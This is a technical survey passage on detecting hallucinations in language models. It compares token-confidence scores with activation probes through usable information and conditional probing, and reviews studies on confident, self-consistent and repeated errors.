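Computing a confidence score from existing token probabilities takes almost no extra computation. A probe on activations needs white-box access and labelled answers, so it is worth training only if it detects errors that the confidence score misses. The probe's AUROC alone can't show this, because the probe and the confidence score may detect the same errors.

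### The chain rule for two detectors

The chain rule used earlier for two features also applies to confidence C and activations A, with Y again the error label:

I(Y; C, A) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; A | C)

The total information about errors is therefore what confidence provides alone plus what activations add once confidence is known.

In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, half of them wrong. It has low confidence in 500 answers, of which 400 are wrong, and high confidence in the other 500, of which 100 are wrong. A flag for low confidence has an AUROC of 0.80 and provides 0.28 bits of mutual information about whether an answer is wrong. One activation probe mostly copies confidence, flagging 90% of low-confidence answers and 10% of high-confidence ones, whether they are right or wrong. Another flags all 100 wrong answers that the model gave with high confidence, and no others.

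| Probe | AUROC alone | Bits alone | Bits added to confidence | AUROC with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly copies confidence | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Fires only on confident errors | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.92 |

The copying probe looks better alone but adds no information beyond confidence. The order of the signals also matters, since confidence would still add about 0.10 bits to the copying probe, which is a noisy copy of confidence.

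### Why exact mutual information is the wrong measure

The network computes each next-token distribution from the final hidden state at that step. The calculation brings in no new information, so by the data processing inequality, the distribution can't contain more information about errors than that hidden state does. When mutual information is measured exactly, the distribution's entropy therefore adds no information about errors beyond what the hidden state already contains.

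The limit doesn't cover every comparison between confidence and a probe. Mean log-probability draws on many steps and depends on which tokens the software picked. Probes often read a middle layer, whose hidden state doesn't determine the final distribution because later layers add more information from other tokens.

The last layer's activations would add next to no information beyond the full next-token distribution. A vocabulary has far more items than a hidden state has coordinates, so someone with the unembedding matrix and exact probabilities for the whole vocabulary could usually recover the normalised hidden state. The activations could still add a lot of information beyond the entropy, which reduces the distribution to one number.

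Running the model again on the same prompt and answer reproduces all the activations and probabilities, apart from small rounding differences. Once the text is known, neither activations nor confidence adds any mutual information with the error label, even though the label is hard to predict from the text alone. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) compare this to encryption in *Conditional probing*. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, because mutual information doesn't account for the work of decrypting it.

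### Usable information and conditional probing

Usable information, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, takes that work into account. It starts from a family V of classifiers, such as all logistic regressions. For an input R, each classifier f in the family gives the true label y a probability f(y | r). The remaining uncertainty about Y is the lowest average loss that any classifier in the family can reach:

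H_V(Y | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(y | r)

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

Here H_V(Y) is the same quantity for classifiers that get no input. If V contained every possible function, usable information would equal mutual information. When V is smaller, computation can create usable information by making a property easier for the classifiers in V to extract. For example, next-token entropy is a nonlinear function of the final hidden state, so a linear probe can't compute it exactly. A confidence score can therefore be more useful to a simple classifier than the hidden state it was computed from.

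In practice, a linear method can recover much of the confidence information from activations. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), linear regression on hidden states predicted a text's log-probability moderately well. Adding log-probability to a probe that already used the hidden states improved it very little. The probe classified sentences by grammaticality, so the result may not apply to hallucination.

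Hewitt and colleagues extended the definition to a second input:

I_V(A → Y | C) = H_V(Y | C) − H_V(Y | C, A)

Their method for estimating it, conditional probing, has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on confidence alone.
2. Train another from the same family on confidence and activations joined together.
3. On new answers, average −log₂ of the probability that each classifier gives to the true label.
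4. Subtract the average for the joint classifier from the average for confidence alone.

If an answer is wrong, and adding activations to the classifier's inputs raises its estimated probability of an error from 0.6 to 0.8, that answer contributes 0.74 − 0.32 = 0.42 bits.

The more common procedure, which Hewitt and colleagues call baselined probing, trains a probe on the activations alone and subtracts the baseline's performance. This penalises a probe for lacking information that the baseline already has. In the example above, the probe that fires only on confident errors would score 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20 in AUROC, although it is the useful one because it catches errors that the baseline misses.

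Hewitt and colleagues tested both procedures on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in an older language model called ELMo. Their baseline was a vector that represents the word without its context. Baselined probing gave 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the next, an apparent loss of 0.04 bits. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits, a loss of 0.02. About half of the apparent loss was therefore information that the word itself already supplied.

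In theory, an extra input can't reduce usable information, because a classifier can ignore it. But a classifier trained on limited data may fit noise in that input, so the measured gain can be negative.

### Adding hidden states to five kinds of output information

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how much activations add to confidence on two cybersecurity tasks, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the open-recall task, the model read the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and gave its identifier from the public catalogues ATT&CK or CWE. A response counted as an error only if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist, so a real but wrong identifier counted as correct. In the multiple-choice task, the model chose one of four options.

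The baseline combined five blocks of information:

- the answer itself, meaning the identifiers or the chosen letter;
- its surface form, such as length and format;
- its text, meaning the full response in open recall and the selected option in multiple choice;
- generation and sampling signals, including token log-probabilities, entropy and agreement among repeated answers;
- the prompt.

This baseline includes much more than token confidence. It covers nearly everything that someone without access to the model's internals could collect, including extra sampled answers, so the gain over it is what hidden states add to that information.

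Li and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each block, then trained another to combine the five scores, a method called stacking. They also fitted a logistic regression to the hidden state about 70% of the way through the network, taken at the identifier tokens or the answer letter, and added its score to the combined classifier as a sixth input. They put all responses to the same prompt in either the training set or the test set. The table gives AUROCs, with 95% intervals for the gain.

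| Model and task | Errors | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open recall | 8.0% of 8,664 | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Llama, open recall | 3.8% of 8,810 | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 18.2% of 1,750 | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| Llama, multiple choice | 18.8% of 1,746 | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) |

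Hidden states helped in all four cases. But they added least on open recall, where they did best alone.

### The ceiling in open recall

Qwen's baseline on open recall was already 0.989, so even a perfect detector could have gained only 0.011. Adding the hidden states closed about 14% of the gap to a perfect score for both Qwen and Llama. On multiple choice, it closed 16% of the gap for Qwen and 24% for Llama. By this rough measure, the two tasks differ much less than they do in raw gains.

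The high baseline may come from how the task works. For Qwen, a classifier using only the identifier had an AUROC of 0.983. An identifier is either in the catalogue or not, so a classifier that has seen an invented one in training can recognise it in the test. Li and colleagues wanted to test on identifiers absent from training, but shared prompts and identifiers linked 99.2% of the responses into one group that they couldn't split.

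Li and colleagues also divided the identifiers into five blocks, tested on one block at a time, and redefined the labels and hidden states to match. Qwen's baseline fell to 0.809 and the gain rose to 0.0285, about the same as on multiple choice. This was a different prediction task, and they don't treat it as a substitute for the test they couldn't run. Still, the result suggests that the tiny gain on open recall has more to do with repeated identifiers than with open-ended answers in general.

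The gain of 0.0016 is also sensitive to a bug fix. The original code mishandled undefined values in Qwen's token log-probabilities, and correcting this raised the gain to 0.0028. On multiple choice, the correction changed the gain only slightly, from 0.0289 to 0.0273.

### How the baseline and the probe change the gain

Li and colleagues also changed the multiple-choice baseline while keeping the hidden states fixed.

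| Baseline | Qwen: baseline | Qwen: both | Qwen: gain | Llama: baseline | Llama: both | Llama: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generation or sampling signals | 0.568 | 0.825 | 0.257 | 0.560 | 0.782 | 0.222 |
| All five blocks | 0.820 | 0.849 | 0.029 | 0.747 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
| All five blocks and the full response | 0.822 | 0.850 | 0.028 | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Without the generation and sampling signals, Qwen's gain is 0.257, nearly nine times as large, but the resulting detector is worse than the one that uses all five blocks. It is even slightly worse than the hidden states alone, which scored 0.829. A paper that compared a probe only with text features could therefore report the larger gain without having built a better detector.

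Llama usually explained its choice, and its median response had 886 characters, while Qwen's was a single letter. Adding Llama's full response reduced the gain from 0.0596 to 0.0387 (interval 0.0264 to 0.0515), so about a third of what the hidden states had seemed to add was available from the visible text.

Stacking can also lower AUROC. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, the generation and sampling block alone had an AUROC of 0.826, slightly above the full baseline's 0.820. The combined detector gained 0.023 over that block, compared with 0.029 over the full baseline.

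The gain also depends on the type of probe used to read the hidden states. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, the gain was 0.0247 with L1-penalized logistic regression and 0.0228 with decision trees. It was only 0.0045, with an interval that included zero, for a neural network with SAPLMA's layer sizes, although Li and colleagues gave that network limited training. On open recall, one version of the L1 regression lowered the combined AUROC by 0.0013.

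A better probe doesn't necessarily add much more, either. For each identifier in Qwen's responses, Li and colleagues wrote a statement that it exists in the catalogue and read the hidden states for that statement. This raised the AUROC of the hidden states alone from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain over the baseline rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

Stacking may also understate how much the activations add. The hidden-state classifier is trained to predict all errors and outputs a single score, so it isn't trained to focus on the errors that the baseline misses. Conditional probing could focus on those errors because it joins the inputs before training. But Qwen's hidden state has 3,584 coordinates and there were only 1,750 multiple-choice answers, so a joint classifier could easily fit noise.

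### Why an AUROC gain is not a number of bits

Li and colleagues' gains in AUROC are related to conditional usable information, but they don't estimate it. AUROC depends only on how a detector orders the answers, while usable information depends on the probabilities it gives them. In the invented example, confidence raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.80 and provided 0.28 bits. The probe for confident errors then raised the AUROC by less, from 0.80 to 0.92, but provided more information, 0.36 bits.

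The error rate also limits how many bits can be gained, because the label has 0.40 bits of entropy in Qwen's open-recall task and 0.68 on multiple choice. Expressing the hidden states' contribution in bits would require the average log loss of the combined classifier with and without them, on the same test answers.

### When confidence beats the probe

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, compared probes with output confidence. They asked seven models 500 TriviaQA questions each and trained logistic regression probes on compressed hidden states. Their confidence score was the product of the token probabilities, adjusted for length. The table gives the AUROC of the probe and of the confidence score. The probe's result is for its best layer and token position, with positions ranging from just before the answer to the fourth answer token.

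| Model | Parameters | Correct answers | Confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117M | 13.2% | 0.645 | 0.677 |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 9.6% | 0.575 | 0.583 |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 21.0% | 0.711 | 0.668 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 33.3% | 0.749 | 0.726 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 29.3% | 0.730 | 0.705 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 43.8% | 0.761 | 0.660 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 64.1% | 0.752 | 0.671 |

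Confidence had a higher AUROC than the probe in the five larger models, even though the probe's position could be chosen from several. For the last two models, the paper's text gives gaps of 0.157 and 0.087, but the AUROCs in its table differ by 0.101 and 0.081.

The probes were probably short of data. Mrykhin and Malykh's linear probe, which had 10,000 training questions, reached 0.762 on TriviaQA with a model of similar size. More importantly, this comparison is baselined probing, so a probe that scores lower than confidence may still detect errors that confidence misses. Roy and colleagues suggest combining the two signals but did not test this.

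Which method does better can also depend on the questions. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), the better of two probes on Llama-3.2-3B had an AUROC of 0.813 on TriviaQA, against 0.664 for the likelihood of the answer. On medical questions, the probe had 0.642 and the likelihood 0.690. This difference is about the size of the statistical uncertainty in each figure, but the probe clearly did not have the large lead it had on TriviaQA.

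### Before the answer begins

Roy and colleagues think the probe's main advantage is that it can read the hidden state before the model generates any text. At that point, its AUROC was 0.663 for Pythia-1.4B and 0.630 for Qwen2.5-7B. They argue that a confidence score isn't available that early because it requires generated tokens.

That is true of their score, which covers the whole answer. But the hidden state just before the answer already determines the first token's distribution, which software can inspect before choosing a token. Gabriel and Wang's first-token confidence is computed from this distribution whenever the answer starts with a content word. It had an AUROC of 0.772 for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA. The two studies used different questions and prompts, but a fair test of a probe on the prompt's activations should include the first-token distribution in the baseline.

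Hidden states may add more when a model reasons before it answers, since its first words then reveal little about the final answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) covers a model that passes each token through the same layers several times. Among 412 responses that had not stated an answer within 48 tokens, a probe on the hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. Surface features reached 0.515, a difference of 0.243 (interval 0.129 to 0.365). The interval is wide because only 45 of the answers were wrong. The difference is large partly because the surface features were barely better than guessing, and another method that used only the visible text did about as well as the hidden states across questions.

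### Detection without correction

If a probe finds a direction in the hidden states that separates wrong answers from right ones, pushing the model along that direction might make it answer correctly. Roy and colleagues tested this technique, called steering. They took the difference between the average hidden states of hallucinated and correct answers and added a multiple of it at the probe's best layer, just before the answer began. They used six strengths, from three standard deviations in one direction to three in the other.

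Steering corrected no wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and steering strength. The direction may accompany errors without causing them, which would fit the weak results from switching off hallucination neurons. Also, if a model never learned a fact, making its hidden state look more like that of a correct answer can't make it produce that fact.

The experiment doesn't rule out other kinds of steering, since it changed one token position and at most one layer at a time. A rate of exactly zero is also a little suspicious, because a disturbance large enough to change many answers would probably correct a few by luck. The steering may have had little effect on what the models wrote. In practice, something other than steering has to handle an answer the detector flags, such as a search, a stronger model or a refusal.

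### Detectors that use both signals

HaluNet (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the detector that came close to InnerExpert on mixture-of-experts models, combines confidence and activations in a small network. It averages the log-probabilities and entropies of an answer, and passes up to 50 hidden states through a layered filter that picks up local patterns. The network learns how much weight to give each signal for each answer. On 284 human-labelled answers, HaluNet had an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.737 for entropy and 0.598 for log-probability.

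Most of that lead can't be attributed to activations, because HaluNet learned from labelled answers, whereas the two confidence scores are fixed formulas. A logistic regression trained on the same features as HaluNet had an AUROC of 0.835, so changing the classifier alone raised the AUROC by 0.039. Hidden states added the same amount for Llama once Li and colleagues had included the full response.

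Tong and colleagues also trained versions of HaluNet with some signals left out. Hidden states did better than log-probability and entropy, and adding either of these to the hidden states often helped, so hidden states and confidence overlap only partly. The test probably understates how useful confidence is, because averaging can hide a brief drop in it. LOS-Net, which uses whole next-token distributions in order, would be a stronger confidence method to combine with hidden states.

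*HADEMIF* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses both confidence and activations to correct the model's confidence. A decision tree estimates the risk of hallucination from output signals such as entropy, the top token's lead and agreement among three responses. A small network reads the hidden states and adjusts the logits, and the tree's estimate controls the strength of the adjustment. For Llama-2-7B, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on five question-answering datasets from 0.118 to 0.070. But the detection score comes from the tree alone, so its gains over perplexity are not evidence that hidden states improve detection. With LLaMA-7B, the tree's AUROC was 0.772 on Natural Questions and 0.843 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.740 and 0.836 for perplexity.

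Two other studies measured how much combining two good detectors helps, but neither used the confidence of the model that wrote the answer, so their results don't show how much activations would add to that confidence. *Grounding Probes* blends a probe on a second model's hidden states with LettuceDetect, a classifier trained to find unsupported text. The probe had an AUROC of 0.894, LettuceDetect 0.864 and the blend 0.924. Itkin combined 33 text-based features with attention patterns from a separate model. For single words, the text features had an AUROC of 0.819 and the attention patterns 0.838. Together they reached 0.866, a gain of 0.047 over the text features and 0.028 over attention.

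### What a fair comparison has to report

Li and colleagues recommend reporting results for the baseline, the hidden states alone and the two combined, along with the gain over the baseline. The gain should have its own confidence interval, computed by comparing both detectors on the same test answers, because the detectors' separate intervals can overlap even when one detector is reliably better.

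If the probe is trained on labelled answers, the confidence baseline should be too, with a similar choice of classifiers and as much tuning. A study should also state whether its baseline uses only the chosen tokens' probabilities or also the whole distributions, the text and repeated answers. A study that used token confidence alone would probably find a larger gain from activations than Li and colleagues did, because its baseline would lack the text and repeated answers. Both kinds of study are useful, but their gains are not comparable.

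Researchers should choose the layer, the token position and the strength of regularisation without looking at the test answers. They should also keep repeated questions, and where possible repeated answers, out of the test set, because overlap with the training data can make either signal look better than it is. To give a result in bits, they have to report log loss as well as AUROC.

To be useful, a gain in AUROC must also improve detection at a cutoff someone would use. Li and colleagues didn't test fixed cutoffs or measure the overhead of reading the hidden states. A gain of 0.03 could mean the detector catches more errors at a tolerable rate of false alarms, or only that it better ranks answers nobody would have flagged.

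## Confident errors that both signals miss

Combining confidence with activations helps only if at least one of them differs between wrong answers and right ones. Some wrong answers look like right ones in both signals. The model gives the words a high probability, repeats them when asked again, and seems to compute them much as it computes a correct answer. Gabriel and Wang expected first-token confidence to miss these errors. Other researchers have tried to measure how common they are and whether activations still reveal them.

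### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model may be confident in a wrong answer simply because it learned the wrong fact. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, excluded that case. They looked for questions that a model can answer correctly but gets wrong, with high certainty, when the prompt changes. Their test has three steps:

1. Ask the question once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. Keep it only if all six answers match the accepted one.
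2. Ask again with extra text that shouldn't affect the answer. In one version, a child wants help with a school project. In another, two students called Alice and Bob prepare for an exam, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. Keep the question if the greedy answer is now wrong.
3. Measure certainty by the first answer token's probability, by its lead over the second most probable token, or by semantic entropy, and compare the result with a cutoff.

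Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations counted as certain under the cutoff that best separated equal numbers of wrong and right answers. Tuning a model to follow instructions made the problem worse. In the base version of Mistral-7B, about 20% of hallucinations had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, while in the tuned version about 20% had 0.9 or more.

The follow-up paper *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) used 56 more ordinary prompts, such as requests for help and standard instructions to an assistant. Of the hallucinations made despite knowledge of the answer, 9% to 43% were highly certain, depending on the model, the prompt and the certainty measure. For base Mistral-7B, the share was 17.6% by token probability and 11.2% by semantic entropy on TriviaQA, and 39.6% and 20.0% on Natural Questions. Even an instruction to be truthful can trigger errors on known facts.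 Llama-3.1-8B normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the arctic fox after a request for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses.

A detector that flags every answer below the cutoff misses exactly these errors, so its miss rate is 9% to 43%. Any imperfect detector misses some errors, and a special kind of error isn't needed to explain rates of this size. The percentages are also shares of a small group of errors. Mistral-7B passed the six-answer test on 64.6% of TriviaQA questions, and the ordinary prompts led it to a wrong answer on about 5% of those. If 17.6% of these errors were highly certain, the highly certain errors affected roughly 0.6% of all questions. The model failed all six attempts on another 31.8% of questions, and the study didn't count how many of those failures were confident.

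*HACK* also checked whether the models had the knowledge to answer correctly. Steering 48 attention heads towards their usual values for correct answers fixed 13% to 21% of errors on questions the models could answer, but only 5% to 7% on those they couldn't. Roy and colleagues' steering corrected no errors, but they didn't separate these two groups of questions.

### Recalling knowledge and telling the truth

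One explanation for confident errors is that the model recalls something real about the subject but misapplies it. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago". That association can lead a model to write falsely that he was born there. Cheang and colleagues argue that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, and only indirectly whether its answer is true.

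Researchers asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for the parents, spouses and birth dates of people listed in Wikidata, using 12,293 prompts. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the next-token distribution changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

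They then traced how information about the person reached the answer. At each layer, they corrupted the hidden states of the name, blocked attention from the name to the last token of the prompt, or corrupted the last token's hidden state. They recorded how much each change altered the output. In correct answers, early layers build up information about the person, middle layers carry it to the last token, and later layers turn it into a word. Associated errors followed almost the same pattern. In unassociated errors, the interventions changed the output much less, which suggests that the model was writing a plausible name or date without using much information about the person.

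The table gives AUROCs for telling each kind of error from correct answers.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Answer token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

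Token probability doesn't help detect associated errors, and even the best probe detects them only weakly. But the way the errors were sorted may account for part of the gap. The sorting test blocks attention to the name, which can change the next-token distribution most when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens, so the test probably tends to put confident errors in the associated group. The tracing isn't fully independent of the sorting, because the name's hidden states can affect the last token only through the attention that the sorting test blocks. The hidden-state probe read only the final layer, and probes often do better at earlier layers.

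Associated errors were more common for well-known people. In the most-viewed of three groups based on Wikipedia page views, they made up 14% of answers, and unassociated errors made up 34%. In the least-viewed group, the figures were 1% and 94%. A detector tested mostly on obscure people could therefore look much better than it would on the people users ask about most.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, support the argument with an experiment that doesn't depend on sorting errors. They trained small language models on biographies of invented people and linked surnames to attributes such as birth city. Each person had the value linked to their surname with probability ρ, and a random value otherwise. Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but perplexity, entropy, attention scores and linear probes were all much less accurate at ρ = 0.9.

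At that setting, a guess based on the surname is right at least 90% of the time, even for people who weren't in the training data. High confidence in the guess is therefore reasonable. Because the exceptions are random, the model has learned nothing that could identify them.

Wang and colleagues found the same trend in GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B on SimpleQA. They couldn't control the associations in these models' training data, so they measured how often the names in each question and answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. Detection worsened steadily as this overlap increased, and most detectors were barely better than guessing in the group with the most overlap, out of five. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, they could measure only stated confidence and agreement among ten answers, both of which rose with the overlap.

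### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) sorted hallucinations by whether a model repeats them. They sampled three answers to each question and kept the questions where all three were wrong. They called an error a ghost if at least two answers agreed and flickering if all three differed. In one ghost, a model answered baseball all three times when asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, but the correct answer was football.

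Darshan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and two diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, which fill in masked text over many steps instead of generating it from left to right. Disagreement among the answers detected flickering errors with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, but ghosts with only 0.34 to 0.55. They note that this gap is largely a result of their method, because they used the same agreement to sort the errors and to score them. They therefore kept the groups fixed and tried other detectors.

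| What the detector uses | Flickering AUROC minus ghost AUROC |
|---|---|
| Disagreement among the short answers | 0.35 to 0.46 |
| Differences in the wording of whole responses | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Differences in the meaning of whole responses | 0.08 to 0.26 |
| Steps within one response, diffusion models only | 0.04 to 0.16 |

The second and third detectors still compare the three responses that determined the groups. For LLaDA, Darshan and colleagues also ran a stricter check with 50 questions per dataset. They sorted the errors using nine responses and scored them using nine others. The gap in wording was 0.31 on TriviaQA and 0.14 on HotpotQA but only 0.07 on PopQA, where the gap in meaning almost disappeared (0.02).

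The detector in the last row works from a single response, using the step at which each token settled and the model's confidence around that point. Its gap was statistically significant in four of six combinations of model and dataset. It detected ghosts with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79, so repeated errors are harder to detect but still detectable. Average confidence didn't help. On TriviaQA, LLaDA's average confidence was 0.951 for correct answers and 0.950 for wrong ones.

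The measured share of ghosts among hallucinations depends on the test for whether two answers are the same. When Darshan and colleagues compared the words in the answers, ghosts made up 16% to 77% of hallucinations. When they instead required each answer to imply the other, 15% to 47% of the hallucinated questions changed group, and ghosts made up 7% to 56% of hallucinations. For LLaDA on PopQA, the share fell from 65% to 20%. The gaps in wording and meaning remained positive in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, so the difference in difficulty is much better established than the share of ghosts.

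Whether a hallucination is a ghost also depends on the model. LLaDA and Dream both hallucinated on the same 347 questions. On 181 of these, LLaDA's hallucination was a ghost and Dream's was flickering. The reverse was true on only 17.

### Illusions, confabulations and expressed uncertainty

Some repeated answers aren't confident errors at all. One of Darshan and colleagues' ghosts is a question about the religion of St George's Cathedral, to which Llama replied three times that there are several such cathedrals and it couldn't determine the answer. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) would not count such a reply as a hallucination. They vary the wording, the instructions and the sampling settings of each question that a model got wrong, and sort the errors into three groups:

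- A semantic illusion becomes a correct answer under at least one variation.
- A confabulation stays wrong under every variation, and the model never expresses doubt.
- Expressed uncertainty also never becomes correct, but the model expresses doubt at least once.

The first name comes from a trick question in psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", although they know it was Noah. The errors in *HACK* are of this kind, since the models could answer those questions correctly. "Confabulation" here means almost the opposite of what it meant for Farquhar and colleagues, who used it for errors that change arbitrarily from sample to sample.

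Kim and colleagues tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 12B. They labelled the errors twice, and the second time, one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know". The table shows how the labels changed with ten variations, and how many errors the seven uncertainty-based methods missed on average.

| Type of error | Share, no invitation | Missed, no invitation | Share, with invitation | Missed, with invitation |
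|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 35.6% | 64% | 35.9% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 34.2% | 4% | 50.4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 22.9% | 32% | 30.8% |

Without the invitation, the detectors missed illusions and confabulations about equally often. With it, they missed half of the few confabulations that remained, though this rate varied widely between methods (standard deviation 33.5 percentage points). Miss rates don't count false alarms, so a method could lower its miss rate simply by flagging more answers.

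Kim and colleagues conclude that detectors are better at finding expressed uncertainty than hallucinations. But they ran the detectors on only the original question, without the invitation to express uncertainty. Before that invitation, most errors in the expressed-uncertainty group had been confabulations, wrong answers given without any expression of doubt. Flagging them is a success if any false answer counts as a hallucination. A more useful reading is that an error is easier to detect when the model would express uncertainty if invited to.

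Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that read internal states detected confabulations best, and those that relied on doubt expressed in words detected them worst. The type of error mattered even more for correction than for detection. When the model was not invited to express doubt, the seven methods corrected 29.5% of the illusions they detected, but only 3.9% of the confabulations.

### What step-by-step prompting does to the cues

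Asking a model to reason step by step usually makes its answers more accurate, but can also make the remaining errors look more confident. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*. The AUROCs below are for the token probabilities of the final choice.

| Model and test | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, step by step | AUROC, direct | AUROC, step by step |
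|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.5% | 97.7% | 0.860 | 0.774 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 80.8% | 91.6% | 0.800 | 0.761 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ARC-Challenge | 67.4% | 87.9% | 0.782 | 0.702 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MMLU | 54.6% | 77.4% | 0.718 | 0.642 |

In all four cases, accuracy rose, detection worsened, and entropy fell by between 54% and 93%. The model's reasoning has usually settled the choice before it picks an option, so the final distribution reflects little of the earlier uncertainty.

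Reasoning may also fix mainly the answers that the model was unsure about, which would leave mostly confident errors even if reasoning made none of them more confident. ARC-Challenge has only 1,172 questions, so Llama's step-by-step AUROC is based on about 27 errors. DeepSeek's result on MMLU is more reliable because it is based on more than 3,000 errors.

In longer tests on question answering and summarization, the AUROC fell in 440 of 768 combinations (57%) of prompt, dataset, model, labelling method and detector. It fell in 64 of 96 combinations for perplexity, 53 for a score based on hidden states and 41 for one based on attention. Cheng and colleagues found methods that compare several answers more robust than those that ask the model to judge itself. In one example, a model gave a wrong answer about Walter Matthau's first film, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0 after it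 generated text claiming to rely on IMDb and Wikipedia.

### How much a probe can recover

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi et al.) describes highly certain errors as "distinctive enough to be singled out" because the same questions tend to produce them under different prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the highly certain errors under the child prompt and under the Alice and Bob prompt overlapped by 27%, against 4% for random sets of hallucinations of the same size. This makes random noise an unlikely explanation. But any lasting property of a question would produce this, so the overlap doesn't show that a detector can tell these errors from correct answers.

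Tests of probes provide better evidence. In *HACK*, methods based on certainty were much less effective on highly certain errors than on hallucinations in general, while a linear probe was only slightly less effective. The researchers then trained a probe on data in which highly certain errors were heavily over-represented. This probe did only 1% to 5% better on these errors than the existing methods.

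In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared probes directly with confidence. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 sampled answers had the same meaning as the greedy answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ, which contains science questions.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
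| Token probability | 0.46 to 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.86 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.69 to 0.79 | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.75 to 0.86 | 0.86 to 0.96 |
| Same-dataset probe plus a second model's hidden states | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.89 to 0.98 |

Every detector did worse on self-consistent errors. The probes kept most of their accuracy, but the two confidence scores lost nearly all of theirs. Probing hidden states can therefore detect many confident errors that token probabilities miss.

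Three differences may explain why these AUROCs are higher than the 0.58 to 0.69 that Cheang and colleagues' probes reached on associated errors in Llama. Self-consistent errors needn't involve a strong association with the subject. Tan and colleagues chose the best layer for each probe instead of always using the last one. Their questions were also more varied, so a probe could gain accuracy by learning which topics a model tends to get wrong. Probes trained on the other dataset scored lower, which fits this last explanation.

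The second model helps because models seldom share these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The method feeds the first model's answer to the second model, trains a probe on the resulting hidden states, and takes a weighted average of that probe's score and the original probe's. For Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.845, and a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. But the larger Llama's hidden states alone gave 0.874, so Qwen's own activations added almost nothing in that case.

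Tan and colleagues also counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If that continues, confidence scores will miss a growing share of errors.

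## Accuracy across tasks, languages and models

Tan and colleagues' probes lost some accuracy when their training questions came from a different dataset from their test questions, while other activation-based detectors lose nearly all of theirs. Everyday use will include tasks, topics and languages that were missing from a detector's training data, so a high AUROC on one dataset is weak evidence that the detector will work well in practice.

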